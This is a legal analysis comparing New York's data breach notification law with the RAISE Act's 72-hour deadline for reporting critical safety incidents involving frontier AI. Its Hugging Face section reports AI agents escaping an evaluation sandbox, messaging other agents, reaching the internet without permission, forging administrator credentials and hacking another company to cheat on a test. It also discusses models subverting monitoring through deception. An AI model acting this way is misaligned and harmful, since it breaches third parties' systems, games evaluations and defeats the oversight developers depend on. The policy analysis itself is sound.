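# Late data breach notices in New York and the 72-hour deadline for reporting frontier AI incidents

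## New York's two reporting duties

New York's General Business Law contains two reporting duties. Section 899-aa, which dates from 2005, requires businesses to tell people when someone has accessed their private data without authorisation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies that train the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.

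The state's Attorney General enforces both laws. That office has penalised companies that sent breach notices late and companies that hid a breach altogether, but it has no such record under the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force. The shared enforcer is a good reason to consult the breach cases on how New York might treat an AI developer that reports an incident late. Those cases do not settle the question, because the two laws require companies to give different information to different people.

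### Section 899-aa

The duty applies to any person or business that owns or licenses computerised data containing private information. The text of the section, published by the New York State Senate as *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), lists what counts as private information. The list includes Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, biometric data, medical and health insurance information, and bank or card numbers that give access to an account, when combined with details that identify a person. A user name or e-mail address together with its password also counts. FindLaw (2026) gives the same text as current on 1 January 2026.

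A business that discovers a breach must notify the New York residents whose information it knows or reasonably believes the intruder reached. It must contact them directly by letter, by telephone, or electronically if they have agreed to that. The business may use substitute notice if it shows the Attorney General that direct notice would cost more than $250,000 or that more than 500,000 people are affected, or if it lacks contact details. It must then send e-mails where it has addresses, post a conspicuous notice on its website and inform major statewide media. Each notice must describe the kinds of information involved and identify the agencies that help with identity theft. Someone who learns that a thief has her card number can then cancel the card.

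Whenever a business notifies residents, it must also notify the Attorney General, the Department of State and the State Police. It must send them a copy of the notice template, the approximate number of people affected, and an account of when and how the notices went out. If it notifies more than 5,000 residents at one time, it must also inform the consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports. A company that merely stores data for someone else need only alert the data's owner.

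The section sets a limit in days for notifying residents and data owners. The business must also notify the Attorney General, but that notice usually has no limit in days and must only not delay the notices to residents. Health care organisations are an exception, because when they report a breach to the federal health secretary they have five business days to tell the Attorney General too. The 30-day limit that people usually mean by New York's breach deadline is therefore for telling residents, while the RAISE Act's 72-hour limit is for telling the state.

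### How the 30-day limit arrived

For nineteen years the section set no deadline in days, even for notifying residents. It took effect on 7 December 2005, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*, and required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Workplace Privacy Report's *New York Enacts Immediate Updates to Breach Notification Law* (2025) explains that the section set no outside limit beyond that phrase. Amendments in 2013 and 2019 did not add one. The old text also allowed a business time to determine the scope of a breach and restore its systems, so a company still investigating had some statutory basis for waiting to give notice.

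Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in December 2024, and it took effect at once. The New York State Legislature's *Laws of New York, 2024, Chapter 647* (2024) is dated 21 December, though Inside Privacy's *New York Adopts Amendment to the State Data Breach Notification Law* gives the 24th. The amendment added an outer limit of thirty days from the discovery of the breach to give notice. It also removed the allowance for time to determine the breach's scope and restore systems, as the marked-up bill on the New York State Senate's website shows. It kept the exception for the needs of law enforcement.

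The old phrase also stayed in, and the thirty days follow it as a proviso, which makes them a maximum. If a company identifies every victim by the fifth day but doesn't write to them until the twenty-ninth, it has met the limit, but the Attorney General could still argue that it delayed unreasonably. This is an inference from the wording, though the older phrase was plainly meant to prevent companies from delaying just because they would rather wait.

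The same amendment added the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to the agencies that businesses had to notify whenever a breach required notice to residents. Taken literally, this required a shop that lost its customers' card numbers to notify the banking regulator. A further amendment, signed on 14 February 2025, corrected this by limiting the requirement to "covered entities", meaning businesses subject to Part 500, the department's cybersecurity regulation. They notify DFS under Part 500's own reporting rule, which has a 72-hour deadline. A bank's report to DFS therefore resembles an AI incident report more closely than a shop's letter to its customers does.

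Companies that notified residents before 21 December 2024 had no fixed deadline in days, so any dispute about timing was about what delay was reasonable. Those older cases therefore offer limited evidence about the 72-hour deadline, which will apply to AI developers from the first day of their reporting duty.

### The RAISE Act's reporting duty

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act reached its present form through two bills. The Legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. Lawmakers then put those changes into a second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The second bill repealed the original Article 44-B of the General Business Law and replaced it with a new one, as the bill's text on the New York State Senate's website shows. Accounts of the Act written in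 2025 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist.

Every frontier developer has the duty to report. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or has started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

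Most of the Act's other duties apply to large developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), they must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Normally every three months, they must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

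Section 1422, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), covers incident reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DFS's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. By Wiley's reading, the developer must still report the incident to DIGIT as well.

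New York gives a business up to ten times as long to notify customers of a data breach as it gives a frontier AI developer to report a critical safety incident. If a developer concludes at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that such an incident has happened, and had no earlier grounds to believe it, its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A retailer that discovers a data breach on the same Monday must write to its customers by 3 February at the latest. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows 15 days for an incident report.

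Section 1422 also allows DIGIT to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply by meeting the federal standard, but it must send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the New York Act.

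The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. DIGIT must consider sending them to the Attorney General but can decide not to. From 2028, it must also give the Governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### Enforcement and the two duties compared

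Under section 899-aa, the Attorney General can seek a court order to stop a violation. The court can also award damages for losses to people who should have received notice but did not, and it can impose a civil penalty if the business broke the law knowingly or recklessly. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), allows the Attorney General to sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

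The civil penalties in Section 1427 apply only to large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that has trained a model above the computing threshold must also report within 72 hours, but the section provides no civil penalty if it fails to. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the Act as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is right for registration and for these penalties but wrong for the duty to report.

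| | Section 899-aa | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Affected residents; also the Attorney General, the Department of State and the State Police, and DFS if the business is a covered entity | DIGIT, within DFS; also an appropriate authority, such as the police, in an emergency |
| Deadline | For residents, without unreasonable delay and within 30 days of discovery; for the Attorney General, usually no day count | 72 hours; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
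| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with civil penalties only for large frontier developers |
| Does the public learn of the event? | Affected residents do; the wider public does where the business uses substitute notice | Not from the report; officials receive anonymised yearly information from 2028 |

Of these differences, the recipient probably matters most when applying the breach cases to AI incident reports. A late breach notice leaves identifiable people without a warning, and the Attorney General can count them, whereas a late AI incident report leaves a regulator uninformed. To show that the delay did harm, the Attorney General would have to show what DIGIT, or an agency it alerted, could have done if the report had arrived on time. That may be easy if the danger was continuing and hard if it was over before anyone noticed.

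One company can also owe both duties. AI developers hold customer accounts, so section 899-aa applies when someone steals their users' e-mail addresses and passwords, whatever the RAISE Act requires. Section 899-aa does not apply if the thief takes only model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, because they are not private information. The RAISE Act does not cover that theft either unless harm results from it.

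### The position in December 2026

In September, Governor Hochul announced that registration for large AI developers would begin in November, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). On the same day, she announced the new AI oversight office's first full-time hire (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

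To register, a developer files what the Act calls a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, offices and major owners, and three contacts who must handle questions from the state. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. Registration matters for incident reports mainly because DIGIT will know whom to call when it hears of an unreported incident.

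There are no incident reports or penalties under the Act yet, because the duty to report does not begin until 1 January. DIGIT can also make rules, and Wiley notes that these could require developers to provide further information after a critical safety incident.

Federal policy makes it uncertain how long the Act will operate as written. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order by President Trump as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* calls the order "aimed at limiting state AI regulation". This description is safer because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Congress could override state law, and state lawmakers have opposed a proposal called the Great American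 AI Act for that reason. In mid-November the proposal was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced, and StateScoop still gave 1 January as the RAISE Act's effective date.

Letitia James, first elected in 2018, will still be Attorney General in January, having won a third term in November (WAMC, *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term*, 2026). On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will also cover consumer privacy and cybersecurity, and its incoming head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. This continuity makes it more likely that the office's habits from breach cases will shape its first AI cases. But the unit was still hiring when James announced it, and it has not yet brought a case under the Act.

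## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A company has to decide whether the law covers an event before it knows whether a deadline applies. Under section 899-aa, that depends mostly on what the data contained and whether an outsider gained access to it. Under the RAISE Act, it depends mostly on whether the event did harm, and how much. A developer may therefore not have to report a serious failure if it did little or no harm.

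### What counts as a data breach

The statute, as the New York State Senate publishes it, defines a breach as unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of private information. Access alone is enough, so an intruder who opens a file of Social Security numbers without copying anything has caused a breach.

Under the section, a business may consider signs that an outsider viewed, used or altered the information as evidence of access. It may consider a stolen laptop, traces of downloading or reports of fraudulent accounts as evidence of acquisition. The business needs only a reasonable belief that access or acquisition occurred, not proof.

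Some events fall outside the definition. Most kinds of data do not count if the business had encrypted them and the intruder did not get the key, but user names with passwords count even when encrypted. Information lawfully made public in government records does not count either. An employee who opens a customer's file in good faith for the business's purposes has not caused a breach unless someone then misuses or leaks its contents.

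One exception also depends on harm. Suppose a payroll clerk e-mails a spreadsheet of employees' bank details to the wrong supplier. Because the clerk had authority to see the data and disclosed it by accident, the employer need not notify the employees if it reasonably determines that the exposure is unlikely to lead to misuse or financial harm. For online credentials that have gone to an unknown recipient, it must also consider emotional harm. The employer must put its determination in writing and keep it for at least five years. If the incident affects more than 500 New York residents, the employer must also send the determination to the Attorney General within ten days of making it.

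The exception for unlikely harm applies only when an authorised person exposes data by accident, and in larger cases the Attorney General gets to read the business's reasoning. If a hacker copies a customer file, the business must report it even if the hacker will probably never use the file.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Section 1420 of the RAISE Act gives four alternative definitions of a critical safety incident. An event that meets any one of them must be reported.

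| Limb | Event | Is death or bodily injury required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out | Yes |
| (b) Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results | No, because very large property damage can also qualify |
| (c) Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
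| (d) Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No, and no other harm is required either |

The deception limb does not apply to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, developers would have to report any of their own tests that elicited deception.

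Limbs (b) and (d) both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. In the New York State Senate's text, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure at least fifty-one people, or to cause property losses, including damage, of over $1 billion. The model must also be doing one of these things:

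- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, so data may count, but section 1423 excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

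The weights and loss-of-control limbs set no minimum number of victims or severity of injury, so a single broken wrist would meet their harm requirement. Financial damage alone would not, whatever the amount. If a developer loses control of a model that then destroys $900 million worth of business records but injures nobody, the event falls outside the loss-of-control limb because nobody is hurt, and outside the catastrophe limb because the damage is below $1 billion.

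The catastrophe limb is also ambiguous. Read most naturally, it requires harm to reach fifty-one victims or exceed $1 billion, because a risk defined by that scale has not materialised until then. On a looser reading, an attack that could foreseeably have killed hundreds but injured only three might count as such a risk materialising in part. No court has had to choose between these readings.

### The Hugging Face incident

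An incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a hard case for these definitions. According to OpenAI (2026), which disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it was testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The models escaped the isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though the company's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

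OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents during a training run, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident on 5 July, after an outage, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the agents had built a message board, and the evaluations resumed.

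Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. In OpenAI's more detailed timeline, the agents broke into an application on another company's cloud platform on the 9th, found Hugging Face credentials on the 10th and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by the 11th. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on the 19th. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on the 20th, so OpenAI learned what its models had done a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on the 21st.

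The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was still checking whether customer data was affected. OpenAI later added that the agents had obtained "limited private data" and had also taken over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Neither company's account mentions an injury.

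California's SB 53 was already in force, but state officials said that the hack did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California has nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### Would New York have required a report?

The RAISE Act does not apply to events in July 2026, but the same thing could happen again after 1 January, when New York would be using California's wording. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, has in substance the same four limbs and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that lawmakers amended the Act in March 2026 to address Governor Hochul's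 concerns by aligning it with California's. California's reading does not bind DIGIT, but a developer could fairly argue that identical words should mean the same thing in both states.

The weights limb is clearly not met. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, and a theft would not have counted without an injury. The loss-of-control limb also fails because the agents hurt nobody, even though agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense.

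The incident comes closer to meeting the catastrophe limb, because the agents' conduct is the kind it covers. They carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and they evaded their developer's control. However, nothing either company has published suggests property damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI has since spent heavily on safeguards to prevent another incident, but that spending is hardly property damage from this one.

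That leaves deception, on which New York would have a real argument. The agents plainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used deceptive techniques to do so, because breaking through a barrier is not in itself deceptive. However, according to OpenAI's timeline, they also forged administrator credentials on one of the company's internal systems, and a forged credential works by presenting a false identity as real. The Act does not specify whether fooling a developer's computers counts as deception "against the frontier developer" or whether the model must mislead the developer's staff.

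The exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI would likely rely on the exclusion because its models were taking a hacking test. But OpenAI designed that test to make the models attack the software it gave them, and it intended them to stay isolated. The argument for the exclusion is even weaker for May and June, when agents in training runs were already finding forbidden ways to reach the internet and each other.

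The hardest question is whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Attorney General could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test by raiding a data platform is far less serious than causing fifty deaths, and that the incident revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The second reply looks weaker than the first, because the limb concerns what a model's behaviour demonstrates, and behaviour can demonstrate that a risk is greater than anyone had thought.

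The result under New York law would therefore probably be the same as under California law on the first three limbs, but could reasonably differ on deception. A developer that did not report would also run a somewhat greater risk in New York, where facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred are enough to require a report, while California's duty runs from "discovering" the incident.

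Section 1425 also limits the Act to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a developer would not have to report an event involving a model outside that limit. A chatbot on sale to the public easily meets the condition. Whether a research model kept inside the company meets it would depend on where its engineers worked and where the computers ran.

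The bill the Legislature passed in June 2025 would have made the case for a report much stronger. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill's definition of a "safety incident", which covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. Either counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of event. OpenAI could still have contested the evidence of increased risk, but the fact that nobody was hurt or deceived would not have settled the question.

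### Near misses

Under section 899-aa, by contrast, Hugging Face would have to notify any New Yorker whose user name and password were among the credentials the agents reached in the same attack, even if the agents never used them. The duty would fall on Hugging Face because it held the data. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, but OpenAI would not have to notify anyone under that section because it neither owned nor stored the data.

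A business must give notice of a break-in even if no harm is likely, but a developer need not report most AI failures unless harm has already happened. If a thief copies forty Social Security numbers and throws them away, the business must still notify the victims. The theft of a frontier model's weights, by contrast, is not reportable under the weights limb until someone is killed or injured as a result. That could be a year later or never, even though this is the event that most deserves early attention.

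DIGIT might still learn of a near miss from large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, since an attack like July's ought to prompt a new assessment. But the next summary could be months away, and it would not cover the event if the developer never assessed it.

### The argument over the threshold

One good reason to keep the threshold high is that AI agents often break small rules. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond permitted limits became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. It also says that most cheating by models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If developers had to report every such episode, DIGIT, which made its first full-time hire only in September, could easily miss a serious one.

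Developers also need to know what the duty covers, particularly when they have only 72 hours to act. In the memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the 2025 bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company can usually establish whether someone has died, but it is much harder to say whether an event is evidence of increased risk, and two competent safety teams could disagree in good faith. The rewrite did not entirely remove this difficulty, since the deception limb still depends on a very similar phrase.

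The case against begins with the Legislature's purpose in requiring reports, which a duty triggered mostly by casualties does not serve well. In the bill text from the New York State Senate, the Legislature finds that reporting lets the government monitor effectively if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. That fairly describes what happened in July, when models proved able to break into another company's systems unaided.

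Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, has drawn the same lesson. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law. Pho reports that Wiener considers this a mistake because the narrower law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Wiener has an interest in vindicating his first bill, but California officials' reading of SB 53 supports his complaint about its reach. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* had earlier criticized the law for not requiring developers to act on a risk that is likely to cause harm "until after harm has already occurred", which leaves employees to raise the alarm. The law's deception provision is a narrow, partial exception.

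The choice of which events must be reported also affects what governments learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It predicts that incidents such as unauthorised access to outside databases will become more frequent, and concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. If the law requires reports mainly after deaths and injuries, it will produce little evidence while these remain rare, and officials will have little to go on when deciding how to prevent the first disaster.

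In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). But the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted pointed out that costly new requirements could also protect OpenAI's lead over smaller competitors.

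The request was mainly about monitoring, not lowering the reporting threshold. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to watch models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Monitoring still matters for reporting, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations in July. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

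A new definition of a reportable incident can easily miss the cases it was meant to cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports at ten deaths or $100 million in damage, well below New York's figures for a catastrophe. It would also require them for a loss of control, or when a model hides its actions from monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But it exempts whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have required a report of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they attacked the company.

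The objection about vagueness is the better argument for a high threshold, but section 899-aa suggests an answer to it. Its definition of a breach is fairly clear without depending on harm, because it describes an event in which an outsider reached certain data. New York could similarly require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a third party's computer systems. That rule would cover the July attack but not a model that looks up an answer on a public website. It would still produce some minor reports, including the few other cases OpenAI found in which its models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on outside services. But the burden would be modest, because a report needs only a few plain facts and the public records exemption keeps it confidential.

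New York may not need a new statute to require reports of near misses. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) provides that DIGIT, in making rules, "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, and its list of examples is expressly open-ended. A developer could object that an agency may not use a rule to undo a threshold that the Legislature chose. DIGIT could better answer that objection if it created a separate report for near misses and left the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged.

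### Recording a decision not to report

For now, only the company will know about many of these decisions. Article 44-B does not expressly require a developer to record why it decided that an event was not reportable. The Act requires developers that publish a redacted document to keep the unredacted version for five years. The June 2025 bill would also have required them to keep detailed test results, but the rewrite dropped that requirement.

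Large frontier developers must publish frameworks that describe in detail how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer does not follow its framework. A company that promises in its framework to document every borderline decision must therefore do so. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the promise out, though the company can still keep the records.

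The breach law's exception for accidental disclosures is a good model because it requires the business to write down its decision and reasons and keep the record for five years. A similar note for an AI event could cover each of the four grounds for reporting. It would record what the model did, when staff first saw it, and how they checked for injuries, including outside the company. It would estimate any property damage and explain the estimate. On deception, it would identify any evaluation that was running and what the developer had designed it to elicit, and explain why staff did or did not see evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The note should also name whoever made the decision and list any new facts that would reverse it, since a theft of weights becomes reportable if someone later gets hurt.

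OpenAI's experience suggests that written decisions also have a practical benefit. One team saw the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July security incident did not know about the message board. A written decision in May, in a file that the security team had to consult, might have led OpenAI to connect the two before the evaluations resumed.

Such a note could become evidence against the developer if the reasoning in it was poor. But the developer would have to do most of the same analysis to file a report, which must explain why the incident qualifies. Without a note, the developer would have to reconstruct its reasoning months later from memory and chat logs, and the Attorney General would have less reason to believe that account.

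The other part of the breach model, sending the larger decisions to the state, is harder to copy. A developer may voluntarily tell DIGIT about a serious near miss, but the public records exemption in the New York State Senate's text of section 1422 protects reports of critical safety incidents and of internal risk assessments. A letter explaining that an event was not a critical safety incident might fall outside that exemption, although the general exemption for trade secrets could cover parts of it. A developer could therefore have less protection when it discloses a near miss than when it reports a critical safety incident, unless DIGIT makes a rule that clarifies the legal status of such letters.

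## When the clock starts

Under both laws, the start of the deadline depends on what the company knows, not on when the reportable event happened, so an intruder can spend months inside a system before any deadline exists. The event or state of knowledge that starts a deadline is called a trigger. Section 899-aa has one trigger, the discovery of the breach. The RAISE Act has two, and its wording leaves room to argue about which one governs.

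### Discovery and the Hilton case

Section 899-aa does not define discovery. A company could date its discovery to the first alarm, to the report that confirms an intrusion, or to the day it works out whose data the intruder reached. These dates can be weeks apart, and now that the section has a 30-day limit, the choice between them can decide whether a notice was on time.

New York's 2017 settlement with the hotel company Hilton gives some idea of which date the Attorney General prefers. *Hilton pays $700,000 to settle late notification and PCI DSS noncompliance charges* (Dissent, 2017), a blog post, reproduces the announcement by Eric Schneiderman, then Attorney General. On 10 February 2015, a computer services provider told Hilton that one of its systems in the United Kingdom was communicating with a suspicious computer outside the company's network. Forensic investigators found malware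 that targeted credit cards and may have exposed card data between 18 November and 5 December 2014.

On 10 July 2015 Hilton's intrusion detection system revealed a second breach. The investigators found more malware, which had potentially exposed card data from 21 April to 27 July, seventeen days after Hilton learned of the intrusion. They also found that the attackers had gathered 363,952 card numbers for removal. Hilton told consumers about both breaches on 24 November 2015.

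That was 287 days after the first warning and 137 days after the second. *Hilton Settles NY and VT State AG Investigation into 2015 Data Breach*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, counts 100 days for the July breach, starting when Hilton received notice of the incident. But the 100 days actually run from the investigator's preliminary report of 16 August. The preliminary report on the earlier breach came on 10 March, 259 days before Hilton told anyone.

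Schneiderman announced that Hilton gave notice "over nine months after the first intrusion was discovered". That count starts on 10 February, when Hilton knew only that one of its computers was in contact with a suspicious machine and did not yet have a forensic report or a list of affected customers. The Attorney General therefore seems to treat a credible warning as discovery. But Hilton's notice was late from any plausible start date, and the company settled, so no court examined the question.

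Hilton argued that there was no evidence that anyone had removed the card data. This mattered because the section then required a company to notify residents only if an intruder had acquired their information, or if the company reasonably believed one had.

The states did not accept this argument, because the investigator had been unable to review all the relevant logs and the intruders had used anti-forensic tools to hide their tracks, which partly explained Hilton's lack of evidence. The settlement set out what Hilton must consider in future when deciding whether someone had acquired data, including any malware on its systems designed to collect card details. Hilton's argument would be even weaker today, because a 2019 amendment made unauthorised access count as a breach even if no data is acquired.

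Hilton paid $400,000 to New York and $300,000 to Vermont. Vermont law already required companies to tell consumers within 45 days of discovering a breach and the state's Attorney General within 14 days, and Hilton had missed both deadlines by months. For five years, Hilton also had to send Vermont the preliminary forensic report on any breach involving card data, which would give the state a dated record of what the company knew early on. The payments settled claims about poor security as well as late notice, so they don't show how much the delay alone cost Hilton. Hilton's public statement, in Fortune's *Here’s How Much Hilton Will Pay to Settle Data Breach Inquires* (2017), was about removing the malware and protecting customers, and did not defend the timing.

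The states' answer to Hilton would also work against an AI developer whose model had deleted or falsified logs. The developer could not safely treat a clean record as proof that nothing had happened. But besides missing logs, the states could point to malware built to steal card numbers and a stockpile of numbers ready to be taken. Gaps in a developer's records alone would not support a reasonable belief that a model had injured someone.

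### Two triggers joined by "or"

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

A determination is a decision, and the company controls when to make it. The reasonable-belief trigger is met once staff know facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. Staff will normally know those facts before the company makes a determination, so the two triggers produce two deadlines, and the section doesn't include the words "whichever is earlier".

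Short summaries of the Act tend to mention only one of its two triggers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the deadline as 72 hours on a "reasonable belief" standard, while Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives it as "72 hours after determination". Compliance officers who relied on different summaries could work to different deadlines.

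#### The case for waiting

A developer that wanted to wait for its own determination could first argue from ordinary grammar. If a landlord tells a tenant to reply within three days of a letter or within three days of a reminder, the tenant could fairly think that a reply within three days of the reminder is on time. If the Legislature had meant the earlier date to bind, it could easily have written that.

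The developer could also argue that the determination trigger would have almost no effect if the clock always started when a company had reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred. A company rarely determines that an incident has occurred before it has those grounds. Because a late report can lead to a civil penalty, the developer would also ask the court to resolve any real ambiguity in its favour.

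#### The case for the earlier trigger

The argument against readings that leave words useless better supports starting the clock at the earlier trigger. If a developer may always wait until it determines that an incident occurred, the reasonable-belief trigger almost never has any effect. If the earlier trigger controls, the determination trigger still makes the deadline easier to prove. A company that has formally decided that an incident occurred can hardly argue that it lacked the facts for a reasonable belief, so the Attorney General needs only the date of the decision.

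Section 1422 also sets no deadline for a developer to make a determination, so a company could postpone the start of the 72-hour clock indefinitely if the committee responsible never met. The section allows a developer to amend its report when it discovers more information, which suggests that lawmakers expected the initial report to come before the investigation was complete.

A court could compromise by applying the reasonable-belief trigger only to developers that never make a determination or unreasonably delay one. Both triggers would then have some effect. However, the Act has no test for when a committee has taken too long, so the court would have to invent one.

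#### The June 2025 bill

In AGORA's copy, the bill the Legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours from "learning of the safety incident" or from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Both triggers depended on what the developer learned rather than on a decision it made.

In the final Act, determining that an incident occurred replaced learning of it as a trigger for the 72-hour deadline. A developer could reasonably argue that this was a deliberate concession to let companies finish assessing an event before the clock started. That argument is probably the best support in the Act's history for a right to wait.

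But the rewrite left the reasonable-belief trigger essentially unchanged. Lawmakers could have let companies wait by deleting it, yet they kept it even while aligning the Act with California's SB 53, which has no such trigger. They could also have followed DFS's Part 500, which counts its 72 hours from a determination alone. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have kept an additional trigger that developers were free to ignore.

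The clock therefore probably starts at the earlier trigger, but no court has decided this. DIGIT could usefully settle the question by rule before the first disputed report. Until then, a developer that counts from its own determination takes a risk it can avoid by filing earlier.

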